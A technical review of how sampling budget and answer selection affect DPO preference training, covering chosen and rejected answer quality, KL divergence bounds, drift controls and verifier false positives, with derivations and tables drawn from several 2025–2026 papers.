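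All these experiments cover a single round of instruction following. Grade-school maths appeared only as a check for side effects, and the number of answers made no consistent difference to the scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.1% on GSM8K before training, 76.9% with the new rule at N = 5, 75.2% at N = 20 and 77.3% at N = 200. In iterated training on reasoning, each round would draw its pool from a changed policy, so the best score positions could change. A pass/fail verifier also gives all failing answers the same score, so none can be picked as the lowest. Choosing among them at random, as Rao and colleagues did, usually gives an ordinary failure.

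### Why the lowest answers teach little

The most direct explanation is that the pairs are too easy. If one answer is excellent and the other obviously broken, the policy quickly learns to separate them, and the pair then has little weight in the DPO update. The training curves fit this explanation. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers reached the lowest loss, and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct the loss kept falling as N grew from 5 to 400, even though the win rate eventually declined.

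Xiao and colleagues also argue mathematically that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 ln N), so the logistic function in the DPO loss saturates and the learning signal weakens. The formula overstates the gap, since √(2 ln N) is an upper bound that gives 3.46 at N = 400 instead of 2.97. More seriously, the argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the implicit rewards. Every pair therefore starts a round with the same weight, however far apart its scores are. A wide score gap weakens learning only if it also makes the two answers easier for the policy to tell apart.

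The paper's results suggest that the size of the gap is not the main cause. If the scores are normally distributed, pairing the highest of 400 answers with one at μ − 2σ gives a gap of about five standard deviations, and so does pairing one at μ + 2σ with the lowest. The first combination scored 49.1% and the second 39.4%. A long lower tail would make the second gap wider, but the lowest answers would then also be unusual in a way that a normal distribution doesn't capture.

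The lowest-scoring answers may be failures of a different kind, such as garbled or off-topic text, that can be detected from a crude cue. Learning to avoid such text would do little for a model that rarely produces it. Reading a sample of these answers would be a simple way to test this.

Another possible explanation is overfitting, where the policy learns accidental features of the outliers that do not carry over to new prompts. Low training loss with a falling win rate is consistent with this, but easy pairs would produce the same pattern. Measuring the loss on pairs from held-out prompts would help tell the two apart. A low loss would mean that the pairs are easy, while a loss much higher than in training would point to overfitting.

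The shape of the loss could make the problem worse. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm changes fastest at small probabilities, so the rejected answer can dominate the update. If the rejected answer is easy to recognise, the policy could lower its loss mostly by making that answer less likely, without learning much from the chosen one.

Hard rejected answers, to which the policy assigns high probability, should keep their weight in training for longer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* that choosing pairs with the largest possible score difference lacks a full theoretical justification. Their method uses the implicit reward of the model being trained to sample hard rejected answers, and they report better results than existing methods on standard alignment tests. Another way to get a close contrast is to correct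 a failed answer and pair it with the corrected version.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives an ideal distribution for rejected answers when the chosen ones are ordinary samples from the reference policy. The rejected answers should also mostly be typical of the reference policy, with a tilt towards those that the target policy would give less often. The strength of the tilt depends on β. At β = 0.1, an answer ten times rarer under the target policy than under the reference becomes only about 1.26 times more likely to be the rejected one, before normalisation. This is a much weaker tilt than always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer. The derivation does not cover best-of-N chosen answers, but it agrees with the finding that ordinary rejected answers can work well.

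### Whether chosen or rejected quality matters more

A larger pool has an obvious benefit if the chosen answer's quality drives learning, as Pan, Cai and colleagues argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). For each prompt, they took five answers from several sources and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on different combinations of these answers.

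On UltraFeedback prompts, when the worst answer was always rejected, improving the chosen answer from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always chosen, the win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% depending on which answer was rejected, and it was highest when the worst was rejected. This is consistent with the harm from rejecting the lowest of 400 answers, because the worst of five is a much less extreme choice.

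A larger score gap can come from a better chosen answer, a worse rejected one or both, so Pan and colleagues also tested the effects of chosen-answer quality and gap size separately. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar gained 7.1 to 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.4 from widening the gap with the same chosen answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion using a simplified model of training, in which more frequent high-quality answers strengthen the gradient.

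These large effects were measured on a chat test. On GSM8K, all seven UltraFeedback tier combinations scored between 78.6% and 80.8%, and scores did not rise steadily as the chosen answer got better. The result therefore weakly supports searching large pools for better chosen answers in mathematics.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put more emphasis on the difference in quality between the two answers. They trained the same Tülu model on answers from larger and smaller Qwen 2.5 models, paired in all 21 possible combinations. Average performance on 11 tests rose as the quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the Tülu model's own, better ones added little.

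Their best recipe used answers from a 3-billion-parameter model as preferred and answers from a 1.5-billion one as rejected. It raised the average score from 57.2% to 63.4%, compared with 63.0% for the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models. MATH accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.6% with either dataset. But preferring answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from 32- or 14-billion ones made the trained model worse, so a positive gap between preferred and rejected answers was not always enough.

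Part of the disagreement comes from how far DPO can push a policy beyond its chosen answers. Pan and colleagues show that if chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

When β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, the formula for the optimal policy gives exactly the distribution of the chosen answers. This case supports the view that it is unreasonable to expect answers much better than the chosen ones, but β is usually much smaller. Suppose the chosen answer is the best of N from the reference policy and the rejected one is a separate random draw. The formula then gives the distribution of the best of 1 + (N − 1)/β answers. At β = 0.1, this is the best of 41 for N = 5 and the best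 of 151 for N = 16. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves the policy towards a distribution far beyond that of the chosen answers.

Geng and colleagues showed this overshoot with a simple target, the number of bold headings in an answer. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model originally averaged 5.9 headings per answer. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two, it averaged 81.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4.

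The two positions are easier to reconcile when answers are sampled from the policy itself. An above-average answer already meets the quality threshold that Geng and colleagues describe, and a pool of five usually provides a clear gap between the chosen and rejected answers. In the 400-answer experiments, lowering the rejected answer from μ + 2σ to the mean raised the win rate by 20 points, but lowering it further added almost nothing. Raising the chosen answer beyond μ + 2σ also added almost nothing.

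### Several pairs per prompt

A pool of N answers with different scores contains N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 10 for N = 5 and 79,800 for N = 400. Using one pair discards most of the answers. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) argues that this makes updates noisy and ignores other good answers to the same prompt. But the extra pairs reuse the same answers, so they add less information than the same number of independent pairs would. This is consistent with the small gain Pang and colleagues found from doubling the pairs on GSM8K.

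Recent methods use a few selected pairs from each pool. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents for online research, pairs each of the two highest-scoring attempts at a task with each of the two lowest. It keeps only pairs in which the preferred attempt scores higher, which left about 21,000 pairs. Using two attempts from each end makes training less dependent on a single outlier, although both rejected attempts still come from the bottom of the pool.

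*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the best of K strategies for solving a problem with each of the others. This gives K − 1 pairs instead of K(K − 1)/2, and no training goes into ranking the weaker strategies against one another. A second stage compares better and worse executions of the same strategy. It deliberately includes pairs with different score margins, because uniform sampling would underuse the subtle comparisons.

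In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) put one chosen answer and several rejected ones into a single loss. They sampled 32 answers per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared ways of selecting the rejected answers. One method took the lowest-scoring answers overall. Another grouped answers by meaning and took the lowest-scoring answer from each group, so that the rejected answers covered different kinds of failure.

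| Selection | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4% | 26.9% |
| Highest against lowest, one pair | 47.6% | 34.6% |
| Highest against several lowest | 50.8% | 35.3% |
| Highest against the lowest in each group | 52.4% | 39.4% |

The single-pair run used SimPO and the others used the multi-answer loss, so the loss may partly explain its lower score. The two multi-answer runs are a fairer comparison. Spreading the rejected answers across groups raised the score by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is within the test's error, and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard. A larger pool may therefore be more useful for finding different kinds of failure than the single worst answer.

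## Distribution shift caused by training on rare answers

A larger pool supplies training answers that the policy rarely writes. With a reward model, these come from the top of the score range. With a pass/fail verifier, they come from harder prompts, where few answers pass. Rao and colleagues argue that moving a model towards such answers can make training unstable even if every label is correct, and they support this with a lower bound on KL divergence that grows with log N. The bound holds, but it applies to a target that training may never reach. The drift they measured grew with N, but the amount of training also increased with N.

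### How far selection moves the data

Suppose a reward model ranks N answers from the reference policy and the training script keeps the best. Let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is Nu^(N−1), so the very highest-scoring answers become N times as common. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio over best-of-N answers:

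$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step follows because log u averages −1/N for the best of N samples. The result is 0.19 nats at N = 2, 1.84 at N = 16 and 4.30 at N = 200.

This formula is only an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. It is exact only for a continuous range of answers with no ties. A language model has a finite number of possible answers, and the same one can appear twice in a pool, so the true divergence is lower for any N above 1. The gap is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. A long worked solution is very unlikely to recur word for word, so the formula is nearly exact for mathematics if the reward model gives every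 solution a different score. It is much too high for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found a clear gap at about 20 samples from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

The formula also fails with a pass/fail verifier, because all passing answers tie. If half of a policy's answers pass, selection can at most return a passing answer every time, which is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. For a prompt with pass rate p, the limit is log(1/p). At p = 0.05 and N = 16, the actual divergence is 1.01 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

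DPO-R1 differs slightly from best-of-N because it drops prompts whose answers all pass or all fail, and picks the chosen answer at random from the passes. The chosen answer therefore has the same distribution as if the model had been sampled until an answer passed. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is then exactly log(1/p), where p is the probability that an answer passes. This is 0.69 nats at p = 0.5 and 3.00 at p = 0.05, whether the budget is 2 answers or 16. A larger N therefore changes the average shift only by changing which prompts are kept. The additional hard prompts raise the average, and the additional easy ones lower it because their shift is close to zero.

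### The cost of solving a hard prompt more often

The bound from Rao and colleagues concerns the policy after training, not the selected data. Let α be the reference policy's chance of solving one prompt and η the chance that the new policy should reach. Now replace every answer with a single bit, right or wrong. By the data-processing inequality, discarding information in this way cannot increase KL divergence, so the divergence between the two policies is at least as large as the divergence between the two bits:

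$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\eta\log\frac{\eta}{\alpha}+(1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}$$

A policy can reach this minimum by shifting probability from wrong answers to right ones while keeping the proportions within each group unchanged.

If a prompt produces its first passing answer on the Nth attempt, its observed pass rate is 1/N, which serves as an estimate of α. With this estimate, the right-hand side grows roughly as η log N. For η = 0.5, it simplifies to ½ log(N²/(4(N − 1))).

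| N | Best-of-N data: divergence at most | Raising success from 1/N to 0.5: divergence at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.39 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 1.96 |

Both figures grow with log N, so they are easy to confuse. The best-of-N figure is an upper bound on how unusual the selected answers are, and it applies to every prompt that a reward model scores. The other figure is a lower bound on how far the policy must move to go from solving a prompt once in N attempts to solving it half the time.

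One pass in N attempts also gives only a noisy estimate of α. Rao and colleagues give a second version of the bound that averages over the plausible values of α, starting from a uniform prior. For η = 0.5, this version is about 0.59 nats at N = 16 and 1.20 at N = 64, so it still grows with log N.

### Why the bound does not establish instability

Rao and colleagues conclude that data built with N = 16 or 64 force the model towards outlying answers, and that the shift is often larger than the optimiser can handle. They expect this to cause either policy collapse or overfitting to a few narrow lines of reasoning. They don't specify whether collapse means a loss of accuracy, diversity or fluency.

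The weak point is η, because DPO has no target success rate. Its loss on a pair falls whenever the chosen text gains probability relative to the rejected text, and this can happen while the policy's overall chance of solving the prompt barely changes. A modest improvement also requires little KL divergence. Doubling the success rate from 1/16 to 1/8 takes at least 0.026 nats, compared with 0.73 for raising it to 1/2.

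The bound also applies regardless of where the training answers came from, so any method that raises success on the prompt from 1/16 to 1/2 must move the policy by at least 0.73 nats. This includes the alternative that Rao and colleagues propose, in which the model corrects its own failed answers, because that method deliberately trains on prompts where two sampled answers both failed. If a shift of this size were dangerous in itself, any method of training a model to solve hard problems would be dangerous.

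The derivation does not give the number of nats at which training becomes unstable, because it covers one prompt, whereas instability depends on how an update for that prompt changes the model's behaviour on all the others. Most prompts in a training set are also easier than the marginal case, so at N = 16 many of the pairs come from prompts that would have had a mixed outcome with far fewer samples.

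The bound does support the weaker claim that reaching the same final success rate requires a larger change in the policy on a harder prompt. A training run that continues until the policy solves its hardest prompts will therefore drift further on them than on easier ones. Measurements are needed to show whether real runs reach that point.

### The measured drift

Rao and colleagues estimated the divergence between the trained Llama-3.1-8B policy and its reference on the MATH500 test problems.

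| N | Average pairs per round | Measured KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,246 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 9,692 | 0.0045 |
| 8 | 13,224 | 0.0058 |
| 16 | 16,241 | 0.0071 |

Each doubling of N added 0.0013 or 0.0014 to the divergence, which is the logarithmic growth the bound would suggest. But each doubling also added between 3,000 and 4,400 pairs, so longer training could produce much the same pattern. The N = 16 run trained on 3.1 times as many pairs as the N = 2 run and had 2.3 times the divergence, so its divergence per pair was lower.

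The runs with exactly 5,000 pairs at every N could have separated the two explanations, but Rao and colleagues report only their accuracy, which hardly changed with N, and not their divergence. Their correction method used more pairs (6,197) than DPO-R1 at N = 2 but had slightly lower divergence (0.0029), so the kind of pair may matter as well as the number. However, the difference is only 0.0002 and is reported without error bars, which is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

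The size of these numbers is harder to interpret than their ranking, because the paper gives neither a unit nor an estimation method. Its derivations use natural logarithms, so the unit is probably nats, but the figures could be totals for a whole answer or averages per token. They could also measure drift from the untrained model or only from the previous round's policy, which the paper defines as the reference.

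The reported figures look unlikely to be whole-answer divergences from the untrained model, although accuracy gives only a rough check. If the divergence over whole answers were 0.0031 nats, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in the probability of any outcome, including a correct answer, to about 4 percentage points on average. Llama's MATH500 score rose by 7.5 points over the untrained model at N = 2. This is not conclusive, because the score comes from greedy decoding, which can change more than sampled accuracy. If the figures are per-token averages, a 300-token solution would have a total divergence of about 0.9 nats at N = 2 and 2.1 at N = 16. Those totals are of the same order as the theoretical figures, whereas 0.0071 nats for a whole answer would be a hundred times smaller than the 0.73-nat floor. Until the unit is clear, the measurements support only a comparison between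 runs.

### Effects outside mathematics

Drift matters most if it damages abilities that the training did not target. Llama's individual scores outside mathematics show little sign of such damage.

| Test | Untrained | N = 2 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 56.2% | 58.1% | 57.0% |
| Programming | 51.7% | 53.9% | 52.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.6% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
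| TruthfulQA | 37.7% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 54.8% | 54.0% |

Only MMLU fell below its starting level, by 0.2 points at both budgets. Less of the benefit seems to have transferred to other tasks at the larger budget, which is a milder effect than the loss of general ability that Rao and colleagues describe. The evidence for this effect is only one run at each N, and the N = 8 run had 2.5 times as many pairs as the other. There is no result for N = 16, where the measured drift was largest.

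### Answers the current policy would not produce

A rare answer still comes from the current policy. A separate kind of distribution shift occurs when the training answers come from another model or an older version of the policy. Researchers call such data off-policy, and data from the current policy on-policy.

Iterative DPO sits between the two. Answers are on-policy at the start of a round but grow stale as the model changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) controls this staleness with a setting s, the number of updates between each transfer of the latest parameters to the model that writes the answers. Training is fully online when s = 1. The Llama runs had an s of about 80 at N = 2 and about 250 at N = 16, so the larger budget also meant training for longer on ageing answers.

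Stale pairs could do harm because a rejected answer tends to dominate the DPO update once it becomes unlikely. On-policy answers start with a relatively high probability, so the gradients of both answers stay useful for longer. In preliminary experiments, *Building Math Agents* found that a learning rate of 1e-6 destroyed the model's reasoning accuracy within a few steps, whereas on-policy sampling at 2e-7 or 4e-7 improved it.

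Some older data can still help. *Building Math Agents* reports a gain from drawing a third of the pool from the previous round's model. Without those answers, accuracy on MATH stopped improving in the third round. By the last round, 76% of sampled solutions were correct, and the paper attributes the benefit of the mixture to more varied answers. When the older answers were only one round old, variety seems to have mattered more than an exact match with the current policy.

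The effect of training on stale answers also depends on the training method. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates and varied how often the answer-writing model was updated to match the model in training. With a delay of 128 updates, GRPO averaged 39.0% on five benchmarks, and a standard correction for stale answers raised this to 40.7%. The paper's own method, which does not reweight answers by their probability under the current model, reached 46.4%, and its accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% at every delay from 8 to 128 updates. In these runs, the estimated KL divergence between the model in training and the one that wrote the answers rose, but accuracy did not fall. This is online reinforcement learning on a small model, so it does not show how DPO would respond, but it does show that divergence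 from the model that wrote the answers need not be harmful.

Training on on-policy data can also lower accuracy. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model and built preference pairs from them in two ways. Pairs based only on the final outcome lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 81.1% to 75.8%, while pairs based on a checklist written for each question raised it to 82.7%. Both sets were on-policy, so a mismatch with the model's own output cannot explain the loss. Yu and colleagues attribute it to outcome checks that miss differences in reasoning, completeness and attention to the image. Their checklist method also requires a clear score margin and limits how often an answer can appear, which may account for some of the difference. The task and scale are far from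 those of the Llama runs, but the result suggests that distribution shift does not explain every drop in accuracy.

### Controls on drift

The most direct control on drift is the choice of reference policy. Keeping it fixed at the starting model pulls the policy back towards the same point every round, whereas drift can accumulate if each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. The other main control is β, which sets how strongly DPO holds the policy to its reference. *Building Math Agents* varied both on its 7-billion-parameter Gemma model over three rounds.

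| Reference policy | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Updated every round | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Updated every round | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Updated every round | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |
| Fixed at the starting model | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |

Keeping the reference model fixed lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH, a larger effect than any change in β. On these tasks, it helped to let the model move further from the starting model. The paper predicts the opposite on tasks outside the training domain, where earlier work found that keeping a model closer to the starting model reduces forgetting, but the experiment tested only mathematics.

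An intermediate β worked best. In the first round, a smaller β gave a larger improvement. By the second and third rounds, the β = 0.01 run was improving less, which the paper attributes to a rapid loss of diversity in the answers available for training. At β = 0.5, each round changed the model too little.

When DPO uses a pass/fail verifier, the chosen answer always passes and the rejected one always fails, so the loss keeps falling until the policy gives only passing answers. For a prompt with p = 0.05, that end point is at least 3.00 nats away whatever the value of β, but a higher β makes each pair lose its influence sooner. Once the chosen answer's log ratio is 10 nats above the rejected one's, the pair's weight is 0.48 at β = 0.01, 0.27 at β = 0.1 and 0.007 at β = 0.5. A high β therefore slows the drift, but stopping it depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

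With a reward model, β changes where the optimum lies. If the chosen answer is the best of 16 and the rejected one is a random draw, the formula from Pan and colleagues puts the optimum 2.47 nats from the reference at β = 0.5, 4.02 at β = 0.1 and 6.31 at β = 0.01. The chosen answers are only 1.84 nats from the reference. At N = 16, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the optimum further than raising N to 64 would at a fixed β.

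A third control is the extra term that Pang and colleagues added to keep the chosen answer likely. In *Building Math Agents*, this term lowered the final scores to 81.7% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH. Partway through the third round, chosen answers had an average log probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it, while rejected answers had −222 with it and −350 without it. Both kinds of answer were therefore less likely in the more accurate run. However, when the model began with only 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, the term raised GSM8K accuracy after one round from 57.8% to 61.0%. The term seems to help mainly while the model is still learning the format and the basic method.

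These comparisons measured accuracy, so the effect of each control on drift is only inferred. Rao and colleagues did measure drift, but at every N they used β = 0.1 and updated the reference every round. Their results therefore cannot show whether a higher β would remove the extra drift at N = 16, or how much it would reduce accuracy.

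## Verifier errors among answers found only after many attempts

With a pass/fail verifier, raising N adds prompts on which the policy rarely passes, and the passing answers to those prompts are more likely to be wrong. Rao and colleagues call this false-positive amplification. It and distribution shift are their two arguments for small sampling budgets. Mathematicians who checked a sample of passing answers found this pattern, although many of the flaws were probably in the reasoning and not in the final result. However, the effect is weaker across a whole training set than among the newly added prompts, and when Rao and colleagues deliberately corrupted a fifth of the labels, the run with the smallest budget lost the most accuracy.

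### How often a passing answer is wrong

Let α be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly, and ε the chance that the verifier passes an answer that is wrong. Assume for now that correct answers always pass. The pass rate is then p = α + (1 − α)ε, and Bayes' rule gives the share of passing answers that are wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

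With ε = 0.05, this share is about 5% for a prompt the policy solves half the time, 49% for one it solves one time in 20, and 83% for one it solves one time in 100.

The formula for the share of passing answers that are wrong does not include N, the number of attempts, so on a given prompt a passing answer from the sixteenth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than one from the first. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that more attempts cannot reduce this share either, for a system that samples until an answer passes. If nothing limits how far selection may move from the original model, the accuracy it loses to verifier errors equals this share.

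N matters because it changes which prompts enter the training set. As in their KL bound, Rao and colleagues look at prompts that first pass on the Nth attempt. Setting p = 1/N and solving for α gives

$$\hat\alpha=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1/N-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

Substituting this estimate into Bayes' rule gives a false-positive share of ε(N − 1)/(1 − ε), capped at 1. They again give a second version, which averages over the plausible values of α, starting from a uniform prior, and simplifies to εN/(1 + εN). The table uses ε = 0.05.

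| N | Point estimate | Average over α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 9% |
| 4 | 16% | 17% |
| 8 | 37% | 29% |
| 16 | 79% | 44% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% |

The point estimate understates the uncertainty at large N. One pass in 20 attempts matches the verifier's error rate exactly, so the policy's estimated solve rate on the prompt is zero, which implies that the pass is an error. But a prompt that the policy solves one time in 20 would also produce exactly one pass in 20 attempts 28% of the time, compared with 38% for a prompt it never solves.

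The averaged version is more reasonable, but it uses a uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally common. Real training sets tend to have many more prompts that the policy almost never solves, which would make the share of false positives among late passes higher than the table shows.

### The newest prompts and the whole training set

These figures apply only to prompts that have just joined the training set because an answer passed for the first time after many attempts. The set also contains pairs from prompts that needed fewer attempts, and from easy prompts whose first failing answer came late. Nearly all the passing answers to these easy prompts are correct.

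Suppose α = 0.5 for half the prompts, α = 0.02 for the other half, and ε = 0.02 for all of them. Then, at any N, 2% of passing answers are wrong on the easier half and 49% are wrong on the harder half. The table shows the result for 1,000 prompts, with one pair from each prompt that has a mixed outcome.

| N | Pairs | Correct chosen answers | Wrong chosen answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
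| 2 | 288 | 264 | 24 | 8% |
| 4 | 512 | 466 | 46 | 9% |
| 8 | 634 | 556 | 78 | 12% |
| 16 | 738 | 610 | 128 | 17% |

The share of wrong chosen answers doubles between N = 2 and N = 16, a much smaller rise than among the newest prompts. The share could never exceed 26% here, because the easier half always contributes its pairs.

The additional pairs contain more errors as N grows. About 10% of those gained between N = 2 and N = 4 have a wrong chosen answer, compared with 48% of those gained between N = 8 and N = 16, because by then nearly every new pair comes from a hard prompt. Still, the N = 16 set has more than twice as many correct chosen answers as the N = 2 set. Whether the larger set is better for training depends on how much damage a wrong chosen answer does, which we cannot calculate from Bayes' rule.

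### When the error rate varies between prompts

The derivation treats ε as constant. Rao and colleagues compare this to a student who guesses the same way on every question, but acknowledge that a multiple-choice question is easier to guess than an open one.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four set-ups for checking mathematical answers, including one that allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. That set-up rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more. The other three set-ups rejected all the off-by-one answers. An average error rate would not show this threshold.

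Variation in ε across prompts can weaken the amplification effect. A policy that guesses at random on a four-option question passes one attempt in four on average, so a sample of just four answers includes both passes and failures 68% of the time. When a question is open and its answer has five digits, a wrong result almost never matches the key, so a pass on the sixteenth attempt is probably correct. Prompts that are easy to guess therefore tend to enter the training set early, which leaves prompts with a lower ε for the later attempts.

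The effect would be stronger if verifiers produced more false positives on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a related case in which a verifier had no reference answer. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%. Stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot, but this result doesn't carry over directly to a verifier that has a reference answer. Only checking passing answers directly can show how these effects balance.

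### A check by three mathematicians

Rao and colleagues ran such a check with Qwen3-8B. The model wrote up to eight answers per problem, and an answer-matching verifier marked them. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. The later groups included only problems whose earlier answers had all failed, which excluded easy problems with a late failure.

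Three mathematicians with PhDs judged 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models judged 1,000 per group.

| Share of passing answers judged false | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

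The values in all three rows rise, roughly doubling from the first group to the last. With 100 answers per group, the mathematicians' seven-point rise from the first group to the second could easily be chance, but the 21-point rise to the third is about three standard errors. Only one person judged each answer, so it is unknown how often the mathematicians would have disagreed.

These percentages probably include answers with the right result and bad reasoning. Rao and colleagues instructed the judge models to pass an answer only if its reasoning was sound, and to fail lucky guesses. They give no separate rubric for the mathematicians, but they treat correct results with broken logic as false positives throughout. In one example, from Llama at N = 16, the problem is to find the reciprocal of the decimal part of √2, which is √2 + 1. The model's answer breaks down into disconnected words before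 ending with the correct number, 2.414, and they count it as a false positive.

Other measurements also suggest that most of the 28% had correct results. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based maths checkers have a precision of at least 0.99, so at most about 1% of the answers they pass have a wrong result. The problems and models differ, but a jump from 1% to 28% would be hard to explain without a stricter definition of correctness. Under that definition, ε is the chance that any flawed solution passes, including one with the right result, so it can be far higher than the rate at which a checker accepts wrong results.

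The rise is also much gentler than the point estimate predicts. With ε = 0.15, the averaged version gives 23%, 38% and 55% at N = 2, 4 and 8, fairly close to what the mathematicians found. With the same ε, the point estimate gives 18%, 53% and 100%. The comparison is rough because two of the groups cover a range of attempts, but it favours the averaged version.

The mathematicians checked answers from Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy after DPO-R1 training hardly changed with N. If so many of its passing answers were flawed, the flaws did little visible damage to final-answer accuracy, at least over four rounds. Accuracy did decline on Llama, but the mathematicians did not check any of its answers.

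### Wrong labels on a fifth of the prompts

A wrong reference answer makes the problem more serious, because every correct answer to the prompt fails and only an answer with the same mistake can pass. Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answer with 0 on 20% of the prompts and trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds. Pairs from these prompts teach the policy to prefer 0, sometimes over the correct answer.

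| | N = 2 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with clean labels | 4,221 | 15,719 |
| Pairs with corrupted labels | 3,722 | 14,823 |
| Matches with corrupted labels | 4.3% | 28.1% |
| Accuracy after round 1 | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy after round 2 | 19.1% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy after round 3 | 16.8% | 20.8% |
| Accuracy after round 4 | 12.7% | 19.1% |

Rao and colleagues describe the match rate as the percentage of samples for which the model found an answer matching the corrupted label. The pair counts suggest it is a share of the corrupted prompts. It can't be a share of all prompts, because only 20% of them had a corrupted label. Of 40,000 prompts per round, 8,000 would be corrupted. The other 32,000 should give 80% of the clean yield, or 12,575 pairs at N = 16. That leaves 2,248 pairs from the corrupted prompts, or 28.1% of 8,000. The same calculation at N = 2 leaves 345 pairs, or 4.3%.

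On this reading, corrupted prompts supplied about 15% of the training pairs at N = 16 and 9% at N = 2. The larger budget added more bad pairs and raised their share of the training set, but the two shares are much closer than 28.1% and 4.3%.

Accuracy showed the opposite pattern. The N = 2 run got worse in every round and finished 5 points below the untrained model's 17.9% and 9 points below the 21.7% that the same budget reached with clean labels. The N = 16 run finished only 1.6 points below its clean-label result of 20.7%.

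This undercuts the claim that small budgets are safer when labels are unreliable. Rao and colleagues attribute the poor result at N = 2 to too few training pairs, but the corruption removed only about 500 of its 4,221 pairs, which seems too few to explain a 9-point drop. Their own correction method also begins with two answers per prompt and finished at 20.4%, so a small budget need not lead to a poor result.

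The experiment doesn't show that large budgets are safe. The N = 16 run lost 1.7 points in its last round, and it might have lost more in further rounds. The paper reports no error bars for these runs. Every corrupted label was also 0, which makes the error unusually easy to learn. Repeating both runs with several seeds and varied wrong answers would show whether the reversal holds.

### Correct answers that fail

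The derivation assumed that every correct answer passes, but in mathematics false negatives are the more common error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of a problem about the probability of finding treasure on exactly four of seven islands. The listed answer is 448/15625, and an exact-match check rejects the equivalent decimal 0.028672. Over 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker produced 52 false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as judge produced 81 false negatives and 168 false positives.

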